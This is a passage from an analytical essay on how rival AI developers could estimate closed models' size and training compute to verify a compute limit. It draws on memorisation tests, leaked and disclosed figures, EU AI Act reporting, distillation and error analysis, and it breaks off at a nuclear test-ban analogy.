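*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests recall of famous texts instead of obscure facts. Almost every developer trains on *Hamlet* and the Bible, so differences in training data should matter less. To check this, Nikolić ranked 37 famous texts by how well each model could continue them. The rankings were very similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for four obscure texts.

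The test gives a model between 4 and 24 tokens from a text and asks for the next word. Nikolić repeats this at 100 places in each text for each of six lengths, with five different prompts. The test is cheap to run because its 123,000 queries per model use only a few million tokens in total. A statistical procedure then reduces the results to a single index that captures as much of the difference between models as possible.

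Nikolić fitted a curve relating the index to size for 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. When he left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, every estimate was within a factor of 2 of the true size. He therefore uses half the estimate as a lower bound. He also compares the unknown model with each of the 19, text by text. If it does better than the known model by more than chance would explain, he concludes that it is larger. On pairs of known size, about 90% of these conclusions were right. The final lower bound is the higher of the two bounds.

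For 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models, the lower bound never exceeded the true size, but with so few cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17%. The bounds were often far too low, ranging from 86% of the true size down to 11%. The lowest was for Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro, which has 1 trillion parameters and a lower bound of 111 billion.

Nikolić then tested 21 closed models. The highest bound was 433 billion parameters, for Claude Opus 4.6, and the lowest was 2 billion, for GPT-5.4 nano. Several models had a bound of exactly 405 billion, the size of the largest reference model, because the text-by-text comparison can't go higher. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all had a bound of 111 billion. Nikolić takes this as a sign that OpenAI stopped making its models larger, but MiMo V2 Pro, which is nine times that size, had the same bound.

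Here are his bounds next to Li's revised estimates for five models that both of them tested:

| Model | Nikolić's lower bound | Li's estimate | Li's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion | 0.50 to 5.1 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 770 billion | 0.24 to 2.5 trillion |
| GPT-5.3 | 217 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.33 to 3.4 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.33 to 3.4 trillion |
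| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion | 0.68 to 6.9 trillion |

Every estimate is above the corresponding bound, so the numbers are compatible. For Sonnet 4.6, the bound narrows Li's interval by ruling out sizes below 405 billion. GPT-4.1 is harder to explain, because Nikolić's curve puts it at 122 billion before halving, 18 times below Li's estimate. The same curve was never more than about 5 times too low for the open mixture-of-experts models. Either GPT-4.1 is unusually bad at reciting famous texts or Li's figure is too high.

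### A bound or an estimate as evidence of a breach

If companies had agreed to build no model with more than 1 trillion total parameters, neither method could have shown that any of these five models broke the limit. None of Nikolić's bounds exceeds 1 trillion. Four of Li's estimates do, but all five of his intervals include 1 trillion. If the limit were on compute instead, the parameter estimates would have to be converted to compute, which would introduce further errors.

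An accusation would be stronger if it rested on a lower bound above the limit. Refusals, poor recall and a mixture-of-experts design all tend to push the bound down, so the accused company couldn't blame them for the result. But a rival learns very little from a bound below the limit. If the bound is only 11% of the true size, as it was for MiMo V2 Pro, a model would have to be about nine times the limit before the bound exceeded it.

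Using the point estimate can reveal smaller breaches but leads to more false accusations. Even a cautious rival, who makes an accusation only when Li's whole interval is above the limit, can accuse an honest developer. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, so it would comply with a limit of 400 billion. But its estimate is 1.5 trillion and the interval starts at about 470 billion, so the rival would still accuse its developer.

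Both methods also assume that the developer isn't trying to hide the model's size. A company with an oversized model could train it to decline obscure questions and say this reduces false answers. Li's test gives an estimate of 236 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with about 1.3 trillion for Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the drop mainly to refusals. A company could also train its model not to recite famous books and cite copyright as the reason. Nikolić says that his method isn't designed to withstand this. Neither measure would cost the company much revenue, whereas cutting prices to make a model look small would.

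A rival can counter some of this by asking each question many times, or by supplying the passage leading up to a fact, as Calderon and colleagues did, and checking whether the model completes it. These techniques recover facts that a model has stored but doesn't readily output. They can't help if the developer removed obscure facts from the training data, because then the model never learned them.

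## Disclosed and leaked figures

Sometimes an outsider doesn't need to estimate a model's size or training compute because someone has published a figure. Its credibility depends on how much of it anyone can check and what its source stood to gain.

| Where the figure comes from | What an outsider can check | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Total and active parameters, by counting them | Very little, though the developer may have a larger model it hasn't released |
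| Developer's technical report | Whether the figures agree with one another, and with the weights if those are public | A wish to look efficient, or to have obeyed the rules |
| Executive's remark | Little, because the numbers are usually round | The interests of investors, customers or a political cause |
| Business partner's slip | Whether the partner was in a position to know | The partner may be repeating a rumour |
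| Anonymous leak | Whether independent sources agree | A wish for attention, or to harm a competitor |
| Filing to a regulator | Nothing, unless the regulator publishes it | A wish to stay under a threshold, balanced by the risk of a fine |

### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with open weights and an unusually detailed account of how it trained the model. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, and 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips. The formula C ≈ 6ND turns the first and third of those numbers into training compute:

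6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The chip-hours provide a check. They come to about 10^10 seconds, so each chip must have averaged about 330 trillion operations a second. An H800 can do at most about 990 trillion a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, and DeepSeek used a mixture of precisions. A third of the lower peak is a plausible rate for a large training run, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. A result of 3,000 trillion would have exceeded both peaks, which would mean at least one of DeepSeek's figures was false.

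Outsiders can verify only the parameter count used in this check. The token count and the chip-hours both come from DeepSeek. A company that reported half its true tokens and half its true chip-hours would show the same rate per chip, so the check can reveal that one number is false, but not that both were changed by the same proportion.

A rival can still infer a good deal from the weights alone. To use 10^26 FLOP on V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, DeepSeek would have needed about 450 trillion tokens, 30 times what it reported. At the same speed, the 2,048 chips it says it used would have taken four and a half years. 50,000 such chips could have done it in about ten weeks, but a developer with that much compute would normally have built a bigger model. A rival could therefore be fairly confident that V3 complied with a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, but much less confident that it complied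 with a ceiling of 5 × 10^24, which DeepSeek would have exceeded by training on 23 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion.

### The dispute over V3's cost

V3's chip-hours cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek says this figure covers only the "official training" and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It would also omit any failed attempts before the final run, although DeepSeek reports that the final run finished without returning to an earlier checkpoint. DeepSeek had already tested much of the design in its previous model, V2. It also used one of its R1 reasoning models to improve V3 during post-training, and the total excludes the compute used to train that R1 model.

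Post-training V3 took only 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the total. An outsider could safely ignore that in 2024, but reinforcement learning now uses much more compute, so 6ND would leave out a larger share of the total for a 2026 model.

Public attention came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Commentators compared V3's $6 million cost with the billions that American companies were spending. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published that month, Amodei accepted the $6 million figure but rejected the comparison, because it set the cost of one training run against the cost of a company's whole research programme. He cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion. If they all ran at the H800's speed, they could have completed V3's entire official training in 56 hours.

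Amodei then asked whether $6 million was believable for a model as good as V3. As the head of Anthropic, a competing laboratory, he knew that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a similar model trained 9 to 12 months earlier, had cost "a few $10M's". He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by a factor of about 4 a year, and he judged V3 to be worse than the American models by the equivalent of another factor of 2 in cost. A cost about 8 times lower than theirs would therefore have been normal. If "a few" means between $30 million and $50 million, Sonnet cost 5 to 9 times as much as V3, close to his prediction.

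Amodei's reasoning makes DeepSeek's reported cost for V3 plausible but can't determine it precisely. His factor of 4 for improvement in training methods is a guess, and published estimates vary enormously. V3 would look slightly cheap for its quality with a factor of 3 and expensive with a factor of 16. If DeepSeek had spent $11 million, Amodei could hardly have told. He acknowledged in a footnote that outsiders can verify a model's size but not its token count.

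Amodei also had a stake in the outcome, since he was competing with DeepSeek and wanted stricter controls on chip exports to China. His essay argues that V3 was an expected step and gave no reason to relax the controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew the opposite lesson, that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use chips more efficiently. The argument was mostly about what the disclosed numbers meant for policy.

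Amodei also revealed roughly what Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost to train. At $2 an hour, $30 million to $50 million would pay for 15 to 25 million chip-hours. If Anthropic's chips averaged the same 330 trillion operations a second as DeepSeek's, training took roughly 2 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The rental price and chip speed are assumptions, and Amodei didn't say exactly what the cost included. Even so, the estimate is about as good as any an outsider could have made from Sonnet's price or response speed.

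### GPT-4 and the 1.8 trillion parameters

OpenAI has never disclosed the size of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. That June, George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that the model consisted of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the machine-learning software PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same" and that people shared such information only privately. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) called the rumour credible but noted that OpenAI had made no statement.

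On July 10, Patel and Wong (2023) published a fuller account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They credited "many sources" without naming any. In the free part, they wrote only that GPT-4 has more than 1 trillion parameters. They reserved the details for subscribers, but somebody had posted them online by the next day. According to The Decoder's summary, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, in 16 experts of about 111 billion each, and OpenAI had trained it on about 13 trillion tokens for about $63 million.

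The two leaks agree almost exactly on the total number of parameters, since Hotz's 8 × 220 billion is 1.76 trillion and SemiAnalysis's 16 × 111 billion is 1.78 trillion. They disagree on the number and size of the experts, which affects the estimate of training compute. SemiAnalysis reported that each token uses two experts, or 222 billion parameters plus whatever the experts share. Training those 222 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If each token also used two of Hotz's larger experts, the active parameters would be 440 billion and the compute about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A rival who took the matching totals as confirmation could still be wrong about the compute by a factor of 2.

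The leaks may also not have been independent. Chintala's reply suggests that one number was already going around the industry, and SemiAnalysis's sources may have heard it in the same conversations.

The best later evidence came from Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI. In his keynote at Nvidia's March 2024 conference, chief executive Jensen Huang presented a model called "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters. According to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024), many people believed it was GPT-4 and that Huang had revealed the size by accident. Nvidia was in a good position to know GPT-4's size, but whoever prepared the presentation could also have taken a well-known number from the internet.

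The 1.8 trillion figure is probably close to the truth. Detailed accounts agree on it, a supplier used it, and no better-informed source has publicly contradicted it. Analysts can reasonably use it with a warning, much as Epoch AI attaches confidence grades to its compute estimates. But a good deal of other analysis now depends on this one unconfirmed number, including Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o.

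### Parameter counts in a Microsoft paper

A leaked figure can look better confirmed than it is once a respectable source repeats it. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim et al., 2024), which tested how well language models find and correct errors in clinical notes, listed parameter counts for several closed models: about 1.76 trillion for GPT-4, 200 billion for GPT-4o, 8 billion for GPT-4o-mini, 300 billion for o1-preview, and 175 billion each for ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the researchers worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, so a reader could easily take the list for inside information.

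The list of parameter counts published by Ben Abacha and colleagues is almost certainly not inside information. They write that they collected the numbers from public articles and "cannot vouch for their accuracy". Their sources are websites and newsletters about AI, and their figure of 1.76 trillion for GPT-4 exactly matches Hotz's. The list's agreement with Erdil on GPT-4o is weak confirmation, because nobody knows where the list's GPT-4o figure came from.

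The list's figure for ChatGPT, 175 billion parameters, is the published size of GPT-3, an older model with a width of 12,288. Finlayson and colleagues estimated a width of only 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran ChatGPT at the time. At the same depth, a dense model a third as wide has about a ninth as many parameters, or roughly 20 billion. Unless GPT-3.5 Turbo was a mixture-of-experts model, the listed figure is several times too high.

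### GPT-6 Astra and the 10 trillion parameters

In July 2026, unnamed leakers said OpenAI's next model would have about 10 trillion parameters. The Chinese AI outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元) repeated this in an August article that relied mainly on an X account called ChrisGPT. The news site Phoenix carried the article on August 10, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), and the financial site 华尔街见闻 ran it under the same headline, so the two sites count as only one source for the number.

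Xinzhiyuan first wrote that Astra would be more than five times the size of GPT-4 if it really had 10 trillion parameters, but dropped the condition a few paragraphs later. The comparison also used a leaked figure for GPT-4, so both sizes were rumours.

Xinzhiyuan's article also reports that OpenAI made its models up to GPT-5.5 by further training a base model from the time of GPT-4o. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said in April that GPT-5.5 was "a new pre-train", according to *GPT 6*, a page maintained by the AI consultant Alan D. Thompson. The article describes "Doug" as a larger model than Astra, due by the end of the year, whereas Thompson lists Doug as OpenAI's internal name for Astra.

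*AI竞赛升温* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that on August 26 a different X account claimed that a third model, Bel, had more than 10 trillion parameters and was Doug's direct successor. If Thompson is right that Doug is Astra, the leakers may have attributed the next model's size to the current one. SemiAnalysis wrote that same week of "future 10–20 trillion parameter models", which suggests the industry expected models of this size but doesn't show that Astra was one.

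OpenAI released Astra on September 3 and has not confirmed a parameter count. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". In October *GPT 6* still listed the model's size as available only to institutional clients, so anyone relying on it would be paying for an estimate they couldn't check. The evidence for 10 trillion parameters is much weaker than for GPT-4's 1.8 trillion, because no source describes the model's design in detail, no partner has repeated the number, and the leakers disagree about which model it belongs to.

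Even a correct total parameter count would not determine Astra's training compute, or whether it stayed under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP. If Astra used the same share of its parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3 (5.5%) and OpenAI trained it on 15 trillion tokens, training would have taken about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. With the share in the GPT-4 leak (about 12%) and 40 trillion tokens, it would have taken about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

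### What developers tell the EU AI Office

Regulators receive more precise figures than the public does. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must record each model's parameter count, training time and training compute. They must give these records on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will.

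Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the training compute total includes post-training and the generation of synthetic training data as well as pretraining. Developers can calculate it from the chips they used or from the model's design and token count, two methods that give consistent results for DeepSeek-V3. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%. That is accurate enough for deciding which models need closer supervision, but under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, a company that used 1.25 × 10^26 could report in good faith that it had narrowly complied.

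A company that supplies false information under the EU AI Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, so a filing is probably more trustworthy than a remark in an interview. But rivals can't see the filing, because the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets. The Commission must also publish a list of models that pose "systemic risk", a category that normally includes models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A model's inclusion on the list would not show whether its training took 2 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

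Companies that agreed to a training limit could waive some of this confidentiality, for instance by letting the AI Office tell the others whether a reported total was above the limit without revealing the total. The others would then rely on the office's ability to catch a false report.

### How a limit would change what companies say

A reputation for training large models currently does a developer little harm. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman calls the model a "generational leap". A rumour that it has 10 trillion parameters adds to that impression, so OpenAI has no pressing reason to correct it. Under a compute ceiling, the same rumour would be an accusation of exceeding it, and OpenAI would want to deny the rumour whether or not it was true.

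DeepSeek was already in a similar position. It gained commercially from looking efficient, and American export rules prohibited sales of Nvidia's H100 to China. DeepSeek's report mentions only H800s, which are closely related to the H100 and were legal to buy until October 2023. A company that had used smuggled H100s would have had strong reasons to write the same thing. There is no proof that DeepSeek used any, but readers have to treat its account as a statement by an interested party, as rivals would have to treat any report from a company bound by a limit.

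The token count is the safest number for a developer to falsify, because prices, response speeds and memorised facts could expose an understated model size but don't reveal how much text went into training. Suppose a company trained a model with 400 billion active parameters on 80 trillion tokens, using 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. By reporting 40 trillion tokens and half the chip-hours, it could claim to have stayed just under 10^26 FLOP without falsifying any other number in its report.

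A company near a compute limit might be able to report a total below it without lying. DeepSeek openly excluded its experiments from V3's "official training", and a company could likewise exclude the first month of a long run or the compute it spent generating training data. An agreement would need accounting rules at least as specific as the Commission's.

Under a limit on training runs, a company's admissions would become more believable than its denials. If an executive told investors that the company had just finished its largest training run ever, after it had told competitors it was keeping to the limit, the competitors would have good grounds for an inquiry. In March 2026 Altman said that OpenAI was training what he hoped would be the world's best model at its site in Abilene, Texas, so rivals learned where and when to look. Company lawyers would probably stop such remarks soon after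 a limit took effect, and outsiders would lose some of the evidence they have now.

Leaks would also be harder to interpret. An employee who knew of a breach would have a stronger reason to speak up, and formal whistleblower protection could make such reports far more useful. But a competitor would also have a reason to plant a false story, and large news sites reported the 10 trillion figure even though no named source had seen the model.

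## From model size to training compute and a finding of breach

Prices, response speeds and memorised facts give a rival a rough idea of N, the model's size in the training-compute formula C ≈ 6ND, but they show hardly anything about D, the number of training tokens. The rival has to guess D from developers' usual practice, which varies widely.

### How much text developers use

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) looked for the best balance and compared two models trained with the same compute. Chinchilla was a quarter the size of Gopher, was trained on roughly four times as much text, and performed better. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter.

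If every developer followed the rule, D would be 20N and training compute would be 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². A rival could then calculate compute from size alone. A model with 400 billion active parameters, for example, would take 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

But the rule minimises only training compute, and most developers also have to serve the model. Training takes 6N operations per token and serving takes 2N, so serving has used as much compute as training once customers have used three times the number of training tokens. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so it would have reached that point after serving 4.2 trillion. A developer who expects heavy use does better to train a smaller model for longer, because the higher one-off cost of training makes every answer cheaper to serve. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that the case for this is even stronger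 when a model makes many attempts at each problem.

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that small models kept improving with more training text, up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though the standard formulas overestimate the gains in very long runs. A rival therefore can't rule out a high token count on technical grounds.

The ratio of training tokens to parameters varies widely even among one developer's models. Meta trained both the 7-billion and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* lists their ratios as 286 and 29. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 1,900. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters grew by a factor of 3.1 a year from 2022, and by August 2025 recent models had about 20 times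 the Chinchilla ratio. If that growth continued, a rival using last year's typical ratio would underestimate this year's training compute by a factor of three.

The *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, one researcher's list of open-weight models, covers releases up to February 2026. These examples use its figures, with the compute calculated as 6ND:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute |
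|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| MiniMax-01 | 45.9 billion | 12 trillion | 261 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 713 | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 1,636 | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 2,353 | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP |

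Qwen 3 has fewer active parameters than Kimi K2 but took more compute to train. A rival who knew Qwen 3's active parameter count and assumed Kimi K2's ratio of training tokens to active parameters would have underestimated Qwen 3's training compute by a factor of 3.4.

Guessing the number of tokens directly works better. The tracker lists nine mixture-of-experts models from January 2025 onwards with at least 100 billion total parameters and a disclosed token count. Their ratios differ by up to a factor of 9, but their token counts range from 12 to 40 trillion, a factor of only 3.3. A guess of 22 trillion would have been within a factor of 2 of the disclosed count for all nine.

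The largest of those nine runs took only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of a 10^26 limit. The closed models that a limit would concern take far more compute to train, and their developers don't publish token counts. Allowing for an error of up to threefold either way seems fair for these models, and possibly generous.

### Compute that 6ND leaves out

Post-training compute used to be small enough to ignore. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that most language models took about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, until reasoning models arrived in September 2024. By one estimate it cites, developers could then scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. The pace can't last much longer than that, because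 the developer soon runs out of chips.

So an outsider in late 2026 knows that post-training may be a large share of total training compute, but not how large. Suppose post-training uses between a tenth of the pretraining compute and three times as much. The total is then between 1.1 and 4 times the pretraining figure, and an outsider who multiplies that figure by 2.1 will be off by at most a factor of 1.9.

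Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, is easy to overlook because the compute used to produce it depends on the size of that other model. For Nemotron-3 Nano, Nvidia had a Qwen model with about 3 billion active parameters rephrase web pages into 2.1 trillion new tokens. At 2 operations per parameter per token, this took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, around 2% of the compute for training Nemotron. A model with 400 billion active parameters would have used 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to write the same text, more than three times the compute for training Nemotron, and the difference would not show in Nemotron's size or token count.

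Developers also build several products on one pretrained base. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training the K2 base on about 15 trillion more tokens, so the newer model took roughly twice the pretraining compute of the older one in total. Epoch includes the base model's compute in its totals. An agreement that counted only the newest stage would let a company exceed the limit by training in stages. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, three stages of 9 × 10^25 FLOP would each comply but would total 2.7 times the limit.

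### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to raise training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue this trend. If training had been capped at 10^26 FLOP, a rival relying on the trend would have expected GPT-5 to breach the cap by a factor of ten.

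GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Epoch AI says the exact numbers are uncertain but thinks it "very likely" that GPT-5 used less. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

Epoch attributes this to the new post-training methods, which it says let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, OpenAI could spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training with the old methods, or $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training with the new ones. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have needed more experiments, more post-training data and more time, and it was under pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that OpenAI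 probably regarded GPT-4.5 as a disaster because it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

If a ceiling on training compute had been set between the amounts used for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, only GPT-4.5 would have exceeded it. A rival judging by capability would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5 was the breach.

The ranking of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 by compute might even change depending on what is counted. Epoch compares only final training runs. It thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

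### Distillation from a hidden teacher

Distillation is harder to deal with, because a rival can measure everything about the product correctly and still miss the breach. Suppose a company breaks a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP by training a model with 2 trillion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^26 FLOP. It then uses this model to teach a student with 200 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and releases only the student. The student's price, speed and factual recall all correctly indicate a model of modest size.

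Distillation isn't suspicious in itself. Erdil thought in 2024 that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both probably distilled from larger models. In the simplest version, the student model trains on text that the teacher model generates. Other versions use the teacher's hidden vectors and token probabilities, which the teacher's owner can always see.

Epoch AI raises, but does not answer, the question of whether a teacher's training compute should count towards its student's total. In the example above it hardly matters, because training the teacher was already a breach, whether or not it was released. The rule matters when both runs are under the limit. A teacher and a student that each took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train would break a limit of 10^26 FLOP if the agreement added their compute together, but not if it counted them separately.

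Adding a teacher model's training compute to its student's means that a teacher trained before the agreement could put every later student over the limit. So could a teacher belonging to another company, and a developer may train on another company's outputs unintentionally, since many of them are on the web. Counting the two models' compute separately lets a company pass capability down a chain of models, each just within the limit.

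Whichever rule the companies chose, a rival would need a way to find out that the teacher existed. Li's comparison of wrong answers can suggest that two models share training, but only if the tester can query both. If the company releases two students of the same hidden teacher, their shared mistakes might indicate a common source, but not its size.

The other clue is a student that performs too well for its size. A rival laboratory could train its own model with the same number of parameters and measure how far it falls short. The student might also reason like a large model but recall obscure facts only as well as a small one, since recall depends on its own parameters. But a small model trained on excellent data with a lot of reinforcement learning would look much the same. I expect a rival would learn about a hidden teacher from an employee or the company's records long before it could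 show from the student's answers that one existed.

### How Epoch AI grades its estimates

Epoch AI, which has more practice at estimating training compute than anyone else outside the companies, explains its methods in *Estimation*. It uses the developer's reported figure when there is one. Otherwise, it prefers to count operations, which for language models usually means calculating 6ND.

Failing that, it works from the hardware. OpenAI said that iGPT-L, one of its ImageGPT models, took about 2,500 days of work by Nvidia V100 chips. Each can do 125 trillion operations a second at its peak, and Epoch assumed that the run achieved 30% of that:

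2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Large runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of peak, so this estimate has some error in it even when the chip-days are exactly right.

When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch can estimate the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then uses the curves to estimate how much compute the unknown model's scores would normally need. To limit the error from better training methods, it can restrict the comparison to models of similar efficiency. It then combines the result with anything known about the developer's chips.

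Epoch grades each entry by the width of its 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Epoch grades GPT-4 as Speculative because its estimate depends on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. A Speculative estimate would have to reach 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP for its whole interval to be above a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

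### Adding up the errors

A competing laboratory should be able to do better than Speculative. Suppose its estimates of a closed model's size and token count are each within a factor of 3 of the truth 90% of the time, and its allowance for post-training is within a factor of 2.

If all three errors were at their limits and pointed the same way, the compute estimate would be off by 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. That is unlikely if they are independent, because a high guess for one will often meet a low guess for another. Errors that multiply become errors that add once we take logarithms, and independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

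combined error = exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 2)²)) = exp(1.70) ≈ 5.5

A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so the central estimate has to be about 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP for the rival to be 95% confident that the model's training compute exceeded a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

If the company used 5.5 times the limit, the estimate would fall below that half the time, and the rival would not allege a breach. For the rival to be 95% sure of catching a breach under this rule, the company would have to use about 30 times the limit (5.5 × 5.5).

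A rival could accuse more readily, but it would then accuse honest companies more often. The table shows how often it would accuse a company under three rules, given the same errors.

| True training compute | Accuse if estimate is above the limit | Above 2 × the limit | Above 5.5 × the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the limit | 25% | 9% | 1% |
| Exactly the limit | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 2 × the limit | 75% | 50% | 16% |
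| 5 × the limit | 94% | 81% | 46% |
| 10 × the limit | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| 30 × the limit | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |

None of these rules works well against a company that trains at twice the limit. The strict rule misses such a company five times out of six. The loosest rule catches it three times out of four, but also wrongly flags half of the companies that train right up to the limit, which most companies would do.

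Whether a false accusation is worse than a missed breach depends on what follows an accusation. If the accuser immediately resumes unrestricted training, a false accusation could destroy an agreement that everyone was keeping. If the accused company only has to show its training records to an auditor, a false accusation is a nuisance, and the accuser can act on weaker evidence.

### Better and worse cases

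Knowing the size exactly, as with an open-weight model, reduces the combined error only from 5.5 to 3.7, because the token count and post-training are still guesses. Combining two independent, equally good estimates of size, perhaps one from prices and one from memorised facts, reduces the error from 5.5 to 4.5.

The error in the compute estimate is larger when errors in model size and token count move together. If the rival estimates the token count by multiplying the model's size by a typical ratio, any mistake about size counts twice. With a threefold error in the ratio as well, the combined error rises to a factor of about 13. The rival could instead guess the developer's compute budget and divide by size to get the token count. The size errors would then cancel exactly, but only because the rival had assumed the compute figure it was trying to estimate.

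Several models from the same developer give the rival more evidence, but less than their number suggests. If the errors were fully independent, averaging four models would reduce the combined error from a factor of 5.5 to 2.3. But the developer probably has the same profit margin and a similar preference for long training runs each time, so the rival will make some of the same mistakes for every model. If half of the error variance is common to all the models, averaging four reduces the error to a factor of 3.8, and no number of models will reduce it below 3.3.

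Checking more models also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a rival checks 20 models that are all exactly at the limit, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the rival has a 64% chance of wrongly accusing at least one.

The conclusion also depends on what the rival believed beforehand. The 95% figure assumes that the rival had no opinion about how much compute the company would use. Suppose instead the rival thinks the company trained either exactly at the limit or with five times as much compute, and its estimate comes out at 5.5 times the limit. That result is only about four times as likely if the company cheated as if it complied. A rival that had put the chance of cheating at 10% should raise it to about 30%, one that had put it at 50% should raise it to about 80%, and one that was already 90% sure, perhaps because of a leak, should raise it to about 97%.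 Two honest analysts with the same measurements could therefore disagree about whether there was a breach.

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union spent more than a decade on a very similar problem. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing it from 1976, although the US Senate didn't consent to ratification until 1990. They checked compliance mainly by measuring the seismic waves from each explosion at stations outside the testing country. American officials put the error of the resulting yield estimates at a factor of 2.

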